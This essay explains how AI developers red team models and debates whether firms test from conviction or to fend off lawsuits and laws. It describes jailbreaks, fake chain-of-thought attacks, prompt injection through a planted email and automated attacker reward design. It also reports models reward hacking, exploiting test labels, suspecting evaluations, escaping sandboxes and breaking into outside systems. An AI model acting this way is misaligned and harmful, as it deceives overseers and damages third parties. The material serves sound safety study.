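- **Which of two models is better.** Both should get the same tasks, scoring and budget, and either the same harness or the same set of harnesses.
- **Whether safeguards hold.** The tester should mount the strongest attack that the expected adversary could afford. An unrealistically large budget would exaggerate the danger.

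The institute's test of GPT-5.5 shows why the last of these matters. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, and used OpenAI's coding agent to build a harness that kept applying it throughout a long task. A tester typing each message by hand might have found the same jailbreak without learning how much harm it made possible.

Instructions can be loose or strict. Testers looking for unknown risks may get a description of the model and freedom to explore. Others get a list of harms, a threat model and a form to fill in. The Frontier Model Forum suggests telling testers which weaknesses the developer already knows about, so they don't waste time rediscovering them.

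For each finding, testers record the request and the answer, or the whole conversation. They add the type of harm, how serious they think it is and why. An agent's failure is harder to document because the tester may also need to record which tools the agent used and what it did with them.

### Grading the results

Someone then has to decide which answers were failures. At OpenAI, staff check whether a company policy covers each answer and, if so, whether the answer breaks it. If no policy applies, they may have to write one.

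When outsiders tested GPT-4o's speech, the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. A fraudster might find this useful, and ordinary users would find it unsettling. OpenAI decided that the model should use only its preset voices, and built a safeguard against other voices and a test to check whether the model used them.

Grading a model's answers gets harder as models improve. A layperson can recognize an insult, but only a toxicologist can tell whether a poison recipe would work, and judging a more capable model's answers may require a toxicologist with more expertise. Even on simpler material, the three reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 study often disagreed.

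Automatic scoring has its own problems, and OpenAI's playbook lists several for evaluators to check. One is reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that satisfies the scorer without doing the task. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. After human reviewers rejected the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

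A test can also contain clues to its answers. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of Astra saw a label in the testing software that included the words "single_true" and worked out that only one would. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

Models may also behave differently because they recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't hiding its abilities. But in 52% of these trials, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the trials without this incentive to score low. Its good behavior is therefore weaker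 evidence of how it would behave without that suspicion.

### From one finding to a test and then to training data

One successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists. To measure how common the weakness is, a developer needs many similar attacks and an automatic way to score them.

Outside testers found ways to make DALL-E 3 produce sexual images, images of self-harm and pictures that could spread misinformation. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more requests based on some of theirs. DALL-E 3 used a language model to rewrite each request before the image generator received it, so a second program checked whether that language model had refused the bad requests or made them harmless. OpenAI could then repeat the test on any later version without paying the testers again.

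Developers can also use the same attacks as training data. They repeatedly show the model variations of an attack and reward it for responding safely. Ganguli and colleagues had already recognized that their attacks could be used both to find specific weaknesses and to build safer systems.

OpenAI has done this with an attack it calls "fake chain-of-thought", in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models, discovered the attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the success rate of such attacks reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1. OpenAI used GPT-Red and its predecessors in training each main model from GPT-5.3 onward, and the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10%.

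A model might learn to resist the attacks in its training data but remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI therefore used an attacker that it had not used to produce training data to write half the questions in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests. The company also checks that the model still answers legitimate requests.

Developers can fix the flaws they find in ways other than retraining the model. In December 2025 OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas web browser after an automated attacker discovered a new class of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in something an agent reads. In a demonstration, an agent that was supposed to write an out-of-office reply read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to their boss instead. The update, described in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), included a retrained model and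 stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI can also respond to such findings by changing its monitoring or the standing instructions it gives the model.

### Retesting and writing the system card

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI retested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, to check that old weaknesses had not returned, and began a new round of attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some retesting is not tied to a release. In May 2025, the UK institute began an ongoing project to test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

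A refusal rate can make a model seem safer than it is, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In one of Astra's tests, OpenAI therefore counted the model as passing only if it resisted every attempt in a series.

The developer then writes the system card. OpenAI's playbook says that an outside evaluator's report should identify the claim the test supports, the model and safeguards tested, the harness, the budget and the checks for misleading results. Readers need the same details to interpret the numbers in a system card. For example, Astra's card explains that its jailbreak tests ran without the public product's filters, so the product would be harder to attack than the results suggest.

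The card's account of the safeguards also summarizes an internal report, deliberately leaving out details that might help an attacker. Within three weeks of publishing the card, OpenAI had corrected some health scores that came from a misconfigured test and added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model reliable elsewhere.

### How an automated attacker learns

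Reinforcement learning makes an automated attacker more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. If the reward depends only on success, the attacker keeps using one trick, as DeepMind's did in 2022, and the developer learns little from the repeated attacks.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* by also rewarding the attacker for varying its attacks.

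Their method works like this:

1. A language model writes a long list of goals, such as getting advice on stealing a car, and a yes-or-no question for judging whether an answer achieves each one.
2. The attacker receives a goal and writes an attack.
3. The target model answers, and automatic graders score the answer.
4. The attacker sees its earlier attempts and writes a new attack for the same goal.
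5. The researchers reward each attack and adjust the attacker accordingly.

From the second attempt onward, the reward is:

reward = success × difference from earlier attacks × brevity

To measure how much an attack differs from earlier ones in the series, a computer turns each attack into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. It then finds the most similar earlier attack and subtracts the similarity between the two from one, so an exact copy would score zero.

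Multiplying the scores for success, difference and brevity stops the attacker from getting a high reward by doing well on just one of them. If brevity is perfect, an attack that scores 0.9 for success but 0.1 for difference gets a reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36. Without the brevity score, the attacker could make an old attack look new by padding it with irrelevant words.

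The researchers found another loophole. An attacker could change the subject and keep the same trick, for example by asking for satirical articles about one crime after another. In the final version of the method, they removed the part of each list of numbers that represented the goal and compared only the rest, which was mostly style.

Researchers tested the methods on GPT-4 Turbo, using a content filter to judge whether an answer was unsafe. Asking a model for attacks worked 1% of the time, with a variety score of 0.24. Rewarding only success raised the success rate to 96%, but variety fell to 0.02. The full method succeeded less often, at 79%, but its attacks were much more varied, with a score of 0.14.

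The 79% counts any answer that the filter flagged as unsafe, but when the researchers checked whether the attacker had achieved the goal it was given, the figure was only 3%. The attacker had mostly learned to provoke whatever answers the filter would flag. Beutel and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker may also learn to fool the grader and get credit for weaknesses the target doesn't have. Results varied considerably from one training run to the next.

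Training alongside a group of defenders also pushed GPT-Red to find new attacks. OpenAI rewarded the defenders for resisting GPT-Red while still finishing their own tasks, so once they had learned to resist an attack, GPT-Red had to find another. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use because it would also be useful to criminals.

### What each method finds best

| Method | Finds best | Main weakness |
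|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Harms that take specialist knowledge to provoke or recognize | Slow, expensive and dependent on a few people |
| Crowds | A wide range of ordinary failures | Little depth |
| Bug bounties | Attacks that take persistence, against a target the company names | Says little about failed attempts |
| Public competitions | Many different attacks on the same target | Covers only the challenges the organizers set |
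| Automated attackers | Large numbers of attacks of a known kind | Misses harms that its grader can't recognize |

Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic concluded crowds and community events offer much more breadth than depth. Anthropic also valued them for educating and involving the public, which matters less to a company that only wants to test a specific safeguard, such as a poison filter.

Developers can reuse attacks from past competitions. Gray Swan, a company that runs such competitions, selected 1,810 prompt injections from its 2026 contests and tried them on Astra. Over 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

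Automated attackers now outperform people at some red-teaming tasks. In a copy of an earlier prompt injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The automated attacker OpenAI built for Atlas also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports.

In these contests, however, someone had already decided what counted as a successful attack. People are more useful before that has been decided. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes using outside experts to explore new risks and automation to produce examples at scale. An automated attacker graded by a text filter would have received no signal that GPT-4o was imitating someone's voice. A person had to hear the imitation before OpenAI could test for it automatically.

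## The view that firms test because it improves their models

Red teaming costs money and delays releases, yet developers took it up when no law required it. The simplest explanation is that they wanted safer models that worked better. People who accept this cite the beliefs of founders and staff, habits engineers brought from software security, and business customers who ask for evidence before they buy.

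### Founders and staff who thought AI could be dangerous

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was thinking about AI safety before the company existed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalls running a weekly reading group on the subject at Stripe, the payments company where he worked until 2015. The group read mostly thought experiments, which he describes as "more philosophy at the time". He decided the best use of his career would be to "help AI go slightly better than it would without me". The interview appeared the day after OpenAI announced Astra, when Brockman had good reason to present the founders as careful people, but he had no AI product to promote when he ran the reading group in 2015.

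Anthropic acted on a similar worry in 2023. Over six months it spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to learn whether its model could help someone cause biological harm, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* The company taught the experts to jailbreak the model and gave them a private interface without the monitoring it uses on its public products. They found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed information at an expert's level, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Larger models were also more capable. Anthropic concluded that, without safeguards, such risks might become real within two or three years, and it used the results to build repeatable tests and protections. A company that wanted only to reassure the public would have had little reason to look for these risks, although by warning of them a company also advertises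 its model's abilities.

OpenAI wrote its concern into its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, even if the company has no plans to release it. Pleasing customers doesn't explain this rule, because they can't complain about a model they have never used. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also expects periods when it will have to work with others to solve serious safety problems before going further. By September 2026 OpenAI was arguing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

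### A habit from software security

Security engineers already attack their own software, so they don't need a theory about dangerous AI to justify attacking their own AI product. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the protections for its training systems and trade secrets included a bug bounty and penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. A company would want those protections even if it didn't care about anyone else's safety.

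Microsoft's AI Red Team grew out of the company's existing red teaming. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Some tested a model alone, while others tested a finished product, such as an assistant built into other software. The team finds the problems, and the staff responsible for each product fix them.

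One of the paper's five case studies describes an ordinary software flaw, which nobody would have found by prompting the AI model. The team examined an AI service that processes videos and found that it relied on an outdated component, which an attacker might have used to reach internal systems. The service's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

The other cases concerned the models themselves. A model that could read pictures usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the instructions were inside an image. The team also connected a chatbot to speech software to show that it could run a scam as a spoken conversation. Two cases involved no attacker. In one, testers posed as people in distress, including a bereaved person and someone thinking of self-harm. In the other, they asked an image generator for people such as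 "a secretary" and "a boss", made 50 images for each request, and recorded the gender of the people shown.

Several of the paper's eight lessons are about where testers should focus. Microsoft's staff recommend starting with the damage a product could do and working back to the attacks that might cause it. A small model with little knowledge of weapons may not need a weapons test. A model used to summarize patient records needs more scrutiny than the same model used to help write fiction. Testers should try simple attacks first, because these often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones and real attackers prefer them.

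Microsoft built PyRIT, a free tool that generates attacks and scores the model's answers, because its staff could no longer test so many products by hand. Even with such tools, testing AI is less exact than testing other software. Engineers can usually reproduce and explain a software flaw, but a harmful answer may appear only some of the time, for reasons nobody understands.

The last lesson is that the work never ends. In computer security, defenders try to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. Microsoft's staff apply the same reasoning to AI through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which the company used to prepare its Phi-3 models. They compare prompt injections to buffer overflows, a software flaw common in the early 2000s that engineers have since largely contained but not eliminated. They don't think engineering alone is enough, and they expect regulation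 to help by requiring good security practices and deterring attackers.

The paper is good evidence that red teaming had become routine at Microsoft. A company that wanted only publicity could have tested a few famous products instead of more than a hundred. But Microsoft's staff don't report how often their findings delayed a release, or what happened when a product team disagreed with them, so the paper reveals little about what Microsoft does when safety conflicts with a deadline.

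OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is based on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

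### Customers who want evidence

Microsoft has also tested AI as a customer. When it learned about GPT-4 in October 2022, it expected its teams to want to build products on the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it had more than 20 specialists in fields such as law, engineering and security look for risks before it added its own protections. A few national security experts also tried the model. More than 50 people later tested Bing Chat in weekly rounds and found risks that the first exercise had missed. Bing Chat still misbehaved within days of its launch. Even so, a developer that expects a customer to test this thoroughly has a good reason to find the problems first.

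Few customers can do what Microsoft did. VentureBeat cites a Gartner survey in which 73% of organizations recognized the importance of dedicated red teams, but only 28% had one. Organizations without one may have to rely on their suppliers' testing. Published standards can give them something to ask suppliers about. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

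The survey is only indirect evidence of customer demand, because it covers organizations' own red teams, not what they require from suppliers. The gap between 73% and 28% also suggests that many organizations value testing more than they are willing to pay for it. Customers also care most about failures that would hurt them. A bank, for example, has much more reason to ask whether a chatbot will reveal account details than whether the same model would help a stranger make a poison.

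### Why private benefits are not enough

A company can sincerely want a safer product and still test too little, because it doesn't bear the whole cost of a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that one more month of testing would cost a developer $20 million in delayed revenue and cut the chance of a serious failure by 2 percentage points. The benefit of that month is that reduction multiplied by what the failure would cost.

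| Invented figures | For the firm | For society, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a serious failure | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Benefit of the extra month (2% of that cost) | $10 million | $100 million |
| Revenue lost through the delay | $20 million | $20 million |
| Better choice | Release now | Test for another month |

The firm skips the month of testing, although society would gain far more from it than the firm would lose. Users would also have to wait for the model, but even if the wait cost them $50 million, the testing would still benefit society overall.

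The same reasoning explains why the firm tests at all. If an earlier month of testing had cut the chance of failure by 6 percentage points, it would have been worth $30 million to the firm, and the firm would have paid for it. Testing usually becomes less productive once people have found the obvious problems, so a firm that considers only its own losses will do some testing and then stop too soon. Competition makes this worse, because a rival may win customers while testing delays the firm's release.

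The extra month of testing would pay for itself only if a failure cost the firm at least $1 billion. Customers could raise that cost by leaving a supplier after an accident. A founder who cares about strangers would also count some of their losses, and in the example the firm would break even if it gave other people's losses one-ninth of the weight it gives its own. So it matters a great deal whether founders mean what they say about danger, and whether they still control the decision when a release is due. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so a firm in a hurry can easily assume that another month would find little.

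### Whether the stated motives are the real ones

Executives have good reasons to describe their motives favorably, whatever those motives are. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* accepts that companies may red team effectively in private, but finds that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Companies also change how they describe themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release of GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also removed the reference to safety from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024.

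Defenders of the companies can reply that some have given up time and money for safety. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In August OpenAI concluded that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while staff red teamed and strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, and the company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

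On 20 September, an AI agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It said it would resume only after it had done more red teaming and confirmed that it had closed the gap, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October.

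OpenAI has not published what these pauses cost. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimated it spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but that figure doesn't include the cost of the pause.

OpenAI may also have paused for reasons other than conviction. Several of its safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes him, also notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that in September, as OpenAI considered slowing down further, it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers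 to its $200 plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing training, because it can use some of the chips to serve customers.

OpenAI was also under legal pressure. California's and Europe's rules already applied to it, and state attorneys general had obtained commitments from it about this kind of safety decision, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out. Altman said that putting safety first would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). A purely commercial firm could give the same reason. After its models had broken into five companies' systems, OpenAI could expect another failure to be very expensive, so pausing might have made sense even for purely selfish reasons.

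Anthropic's later delay is somewhat better evidence of conviction. In August the company had insisted that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said no specific security incident had prompted the decision (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems that year, and the company too was preparing to sell shares.

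Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development in the same essay. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Even if both companies are sincere, they are asking for rules that would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage for them.

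## The view that firms test to limit outside pressure

A less charitable explanation is that developers test to protect themselves from reporters, courts and lawmakers. A company under suspicion needs to show that it took care, and a red team is a fairly cheap way to do so. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) makes part of this argument. It attributes companies' speed in setting up red teams to "financial, reputational, and regulatory incentives", and adds that red teaming reassures the public, governments and investors.

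### The press, the courts and the government

The chatbot Tay quickly embarrassed its maker in 2016, and public attention still affects what companies test. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) reports interviews with people who work on responsible AI. One said the public was already so aware of fairness and privacy that it was easy to get support for bias tests and privacy reviews. This suggests that it would be harder to get a budget for a test about poisons if no reporter had asked about it. Another company kept quiet about its work because claiming to be responsible might attract scrutiny.

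Publicity can also make companies publish less. GPT-4's system card included examples of what testers had got an early version to write, such as racist jokes, instructions for laundering money and threatening letters. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* called the contents of such cards "downright shocking". By the release of o1 in September 2024, OpenAI had switched to less detailed accounts, built around ratings for four catastrophic risks. OpenAI may have thought those risks mattered more, but ratings are also less likely to make headlines than examples of harmful output.

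A developer sued for negligence could use its test records to show that it had been careful. The same records could cause it to lose the case if they showed that it released a model after testers had obtained a poison recipe from it. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives a company a reason to test its models and fix the problems it finds, but also a reason not to write everything down.

Some proposals would let developers use published safety reports to defend themselves in court. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. To qualify, a developer would have to show that it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

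Governments can act faster than courts. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Trump administration ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic turned the model off for everyone. Sherwood News reported that officials had given Anthropic verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which the company considered minor. It also said Amazon's researchers had reportedly got past some of the model's restrictions. A developer that expects such orders has good reason to find jailbreaks before others do, even if its executives aren't concerned about preventing harm.

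### What a test record tells outsiders

Customers and lawmakers can't inspect a model themselves, so they have to infer its safety from what the developer shows them. In theory, they should be able to identify unsafe companies by their silence. If companies can prove their quality for free, the best one will do so. Buyers will then think less of the rest, so the next best will also disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that this process often fails in practice because sellers choose what to reveal. For example, a developer might report only the requests its model refused.

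Partial information can still help people avoid bad AI systems. In an experiment, Erlei and colleagues let people hand decisions to AI systems from a pool that included bad ones. When participants saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they avoided enough bad systems to offset a doubling of their number. The benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the pool. But the researchers chose which score to show, and it was always true, whereas a developer that writes its own system card can pick its most flattering score.

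A record is more convincing if a careless company would lose money by copying it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains the economist Michael Spence's 1973 finding that education can reveal a worker's ability, provided that it is sufficiently harder for less able workers to obtain. Suppose that customers will pay 20 more for a model that has passed a demanding outside test. A careful developer can pass by spending 5, but a careless one would have to spend 30 because it would need to repair its model first. The careful developer gains 15 by taking the test and the careless one would lose 10, so only the careful one takes it.

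A press release about "rigorous red teaming" might cost two companies 1 unit each. Both would issue it, so customers could not use it to tell the companies apart. A test that cost each company 15 units would be no more informative, because both would still find it worth buying. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that costly signals work only if honest companies can bear the cost and companies deal with their audience repeatedly.

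CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counts public commitments to test AI models as costly signals, because a company that backs out suffers political, reputational or financial harm. The amount of harm depends on who can enforce the promise. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied.

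Giving up sales is stronger evidence of a firm's sincerity than making a promise. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. But Anthropic still gave selected partners access, and the card advertised the most capable model the company had ever built.

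Developers may also withhold warnings to avoid helping competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that may reveal its research progress to a competitor if it publishes evidence of a dangerous ability. In the model, more advanced laboratories lose more if the competitor speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. If Ding is right, a leading developer's silence is poor evidence that its testers found nothing.

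### How voluntary testing can head off a law

Companies may also test to make a law seem unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a similar strategy for pollution. Citizens who want a law have to organize and lobby for it, which is expensive. An industry can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily giving citizens enough of what they want that the rest is not worth the expense.

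Suppose a testing law would be worth 80 to the public and cost the industry 100. A campaign for it would cost the public 50 and succeed. If the industry does nothing, the public campaigns and gains a net 30.

Now suppose the industry sets up a voluntary testing program that costs it 30 and is worth 40 to the public. A law would add only another 40, which is less than the cost of a campaign, so the public doesn't campaign.

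| Invented figures | Industry does nothing | Industry tests voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Value of testing to the public | 80 | 40 |
| Cost of the campaign | 50 | 0 |
| Public's net gain | 30 | 40 |
| Industry's cost | 100 | 30 |

The industry saves 70, and the public is 10 better off than if it had fought for the law. But the industry could have offered less. Any program worth more than 30 to the public would have prevented the campaign, so one worth 31 would have been enough, and it would have left the public only 1 better off.

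How much firms test depends on the threat of a campaign. If a campaign would cost 90, nobody will start one and the industry has no need to test. If a scandal makes people angry enough to organize for 20, the testing program has to be worth more than 60 to them to prevent a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this effect in data on toxic chemicals, where companies reduced their releases as membership in conservation groups grew.

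The example assumes that the public can act together, knows what the law and the program are worth, and is certain to win. If the public had only an even chance of winning, the expected value of a campaign would be 40, and the public wouldn't pay 50 for it even if companies did no testing.

It also treats the industry as a single company. If ten companies split the cost of the program equally, one that dropped out would save 3 and still benefit from the absence of a law. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that an industry body can bind its members but not companies that never joined. Members may also cheat. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models an AI race as a game in which some players sign a safety agreement to exploit those who keep it.

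The most important assumption is that the program lasts. Suppose the industry stops testing once the public has lost interest. If people notice and a campaign still costs them 50, they will campaign and get their law. An industry that expects this will keep testing. If people don't notice, the industry saves another 30 and the public gets nothing. The industry can also stop openly if the campaign's supporters have moved on and reorganizing them would now cost 90. In both cases the public would have done better to insist on the law at the start. This danger is greater for AI than for pollution because outsiders can measure a chemical release more easily than the quality of a red team.

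However, some voluntary agreements don't prevent a law. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) shows that governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible. The 2023 White House commitments could be an example, since Congress has never passed a law on AI testing.

### Lobbying for and against testing laws

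The White House announced those commitments as public excitement about AI was reaching a peak (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). That timing fits the model, and a year later OpenAI cited the commitments when it opposed a law.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models' risks and adopt safeguards, subject to outside audit, before releasing them. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024. The company argued that federal agencies were better equipped to deal with threats such as biological weapons, and listed the White House commitments among the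 federal efforts already under way. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this warning a "tired argument" because the bill would cover any company serving Californians.

That same month, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, and in September Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. This is probably the best American evidence that voluntary testing prevents legislation, but it is far from conclusive. In its letter, OpenAI also supported federal legislation for the institute, and nothing in the record shows that the companies' promises changed Newsom's mind.

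OpenAI made a more direct proposal in a letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom on 11 August 2025. Its chief of global affairs asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI and had announced that it would sign the Code, so its voluntary commitments would have exempted it from California's requirements.

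California passed SB 53 anyway. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". The companies had shown that the practices were feasible, which made them easier to require. The model does not account for the possibility that a voluntary program can make a law easier to pass as well as less necessary.

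By 2026 OpenAI was asking for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company urged California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules, including testing and independent assessment. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI's growing role in its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

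He also endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had not supported some of them before:

- SB 813, on designating independent organizations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on the registration and independence of AI auditors
- SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

All four bills had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them that late, so the endorsement is weak evidence of conviction. The call for federal rules is stronger evidence, because those rules would bind OpenAI if Congress adopted them. But the company was also preparing to sell shares and trying to recover from its security failures. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked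 a German website that spring, and that officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

OpenAI also negotiated with campaigners over children's safety. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) reported that the company and the advocacy group Common Sense Media merged their competing California ballot measures on chatbots in January 2026. OpenAI responded to a campaign by helping to write the proposed law, which may cost less than fighting the law or testing enough to make it unnecessary. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta and later helped California legislators draft AI bills, is skeptical of chief executives who say they want regulation. He told Miller that the industry works behind the scenes to weaken or kill bills it dislikes.

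### Rules that smaller rivals cannot afford

A large company might sincerely want a law because its competitors would find it harder to obey. Innes and Sam (2008) list raising rivals' costs among the possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts, along with avoiding lawsuits, boycotts and inspections. A testing rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take 0.5% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and 10% from one with $500 million.

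Darren Kimura, who runs the AI controls company AI Squared, made this argument about OpenAI's August proposal. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and review committees could create a "moat" around established companies, though he thought the protections might also be needed. OpenAI had told Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb such costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

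However, OpenAI made that point when it asked for smaller companies to be exempt, and Lehane's 2026 proposal would cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". SB 53 also reserves its heavier duties for large developers. These limits remove much of the basis for the charge. But the companies most likely to suffer are those just large enough to be covered, which are also the closest to challenging the leaders.

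*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a more general reason to worry. An industry has more money and more at stake in a rule than any individual citizen, and AI companies know far more about their products than regulators do. Even if OpenAI's current proposals are fair, large developers will probably have a lot of influence over the details. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that AI will threaten other powerful groups, including lawyers, schools and the healthcare industry, which could also try to influence a regulator.

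### Which motive better fits the record

The two accounts of why firms test make different predictions:

| | Firms test to improve their models | Firms test to limit outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms they test | Those that worry staff or would hurt customers, even if few outsiders have heard of them | Those in the news, in lawsuits or in proposed laws |
| When testing grows | When models gain new abilities | After scandals and when a law looks likely |
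| When testing lapses | When delay becomes too expensive | When the threat of a law recedes or outsiders can't see |

The harms that developers chose to test for give some support to each view. Few voters were worried about chatbots copying themselves when the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for it, and the White House put self-copying on its list only after OpenAI had published the result. In that case the government took up a concern that the developers already had. But the large experiments of 2022 at DeepMind and Anthropic dealt mainly with offensive answers, the kind of failure that had made Tay notorious. Some staff also found it easy to get support for bias and privacy tests, as we would expect if firms test to limit outside pressure.

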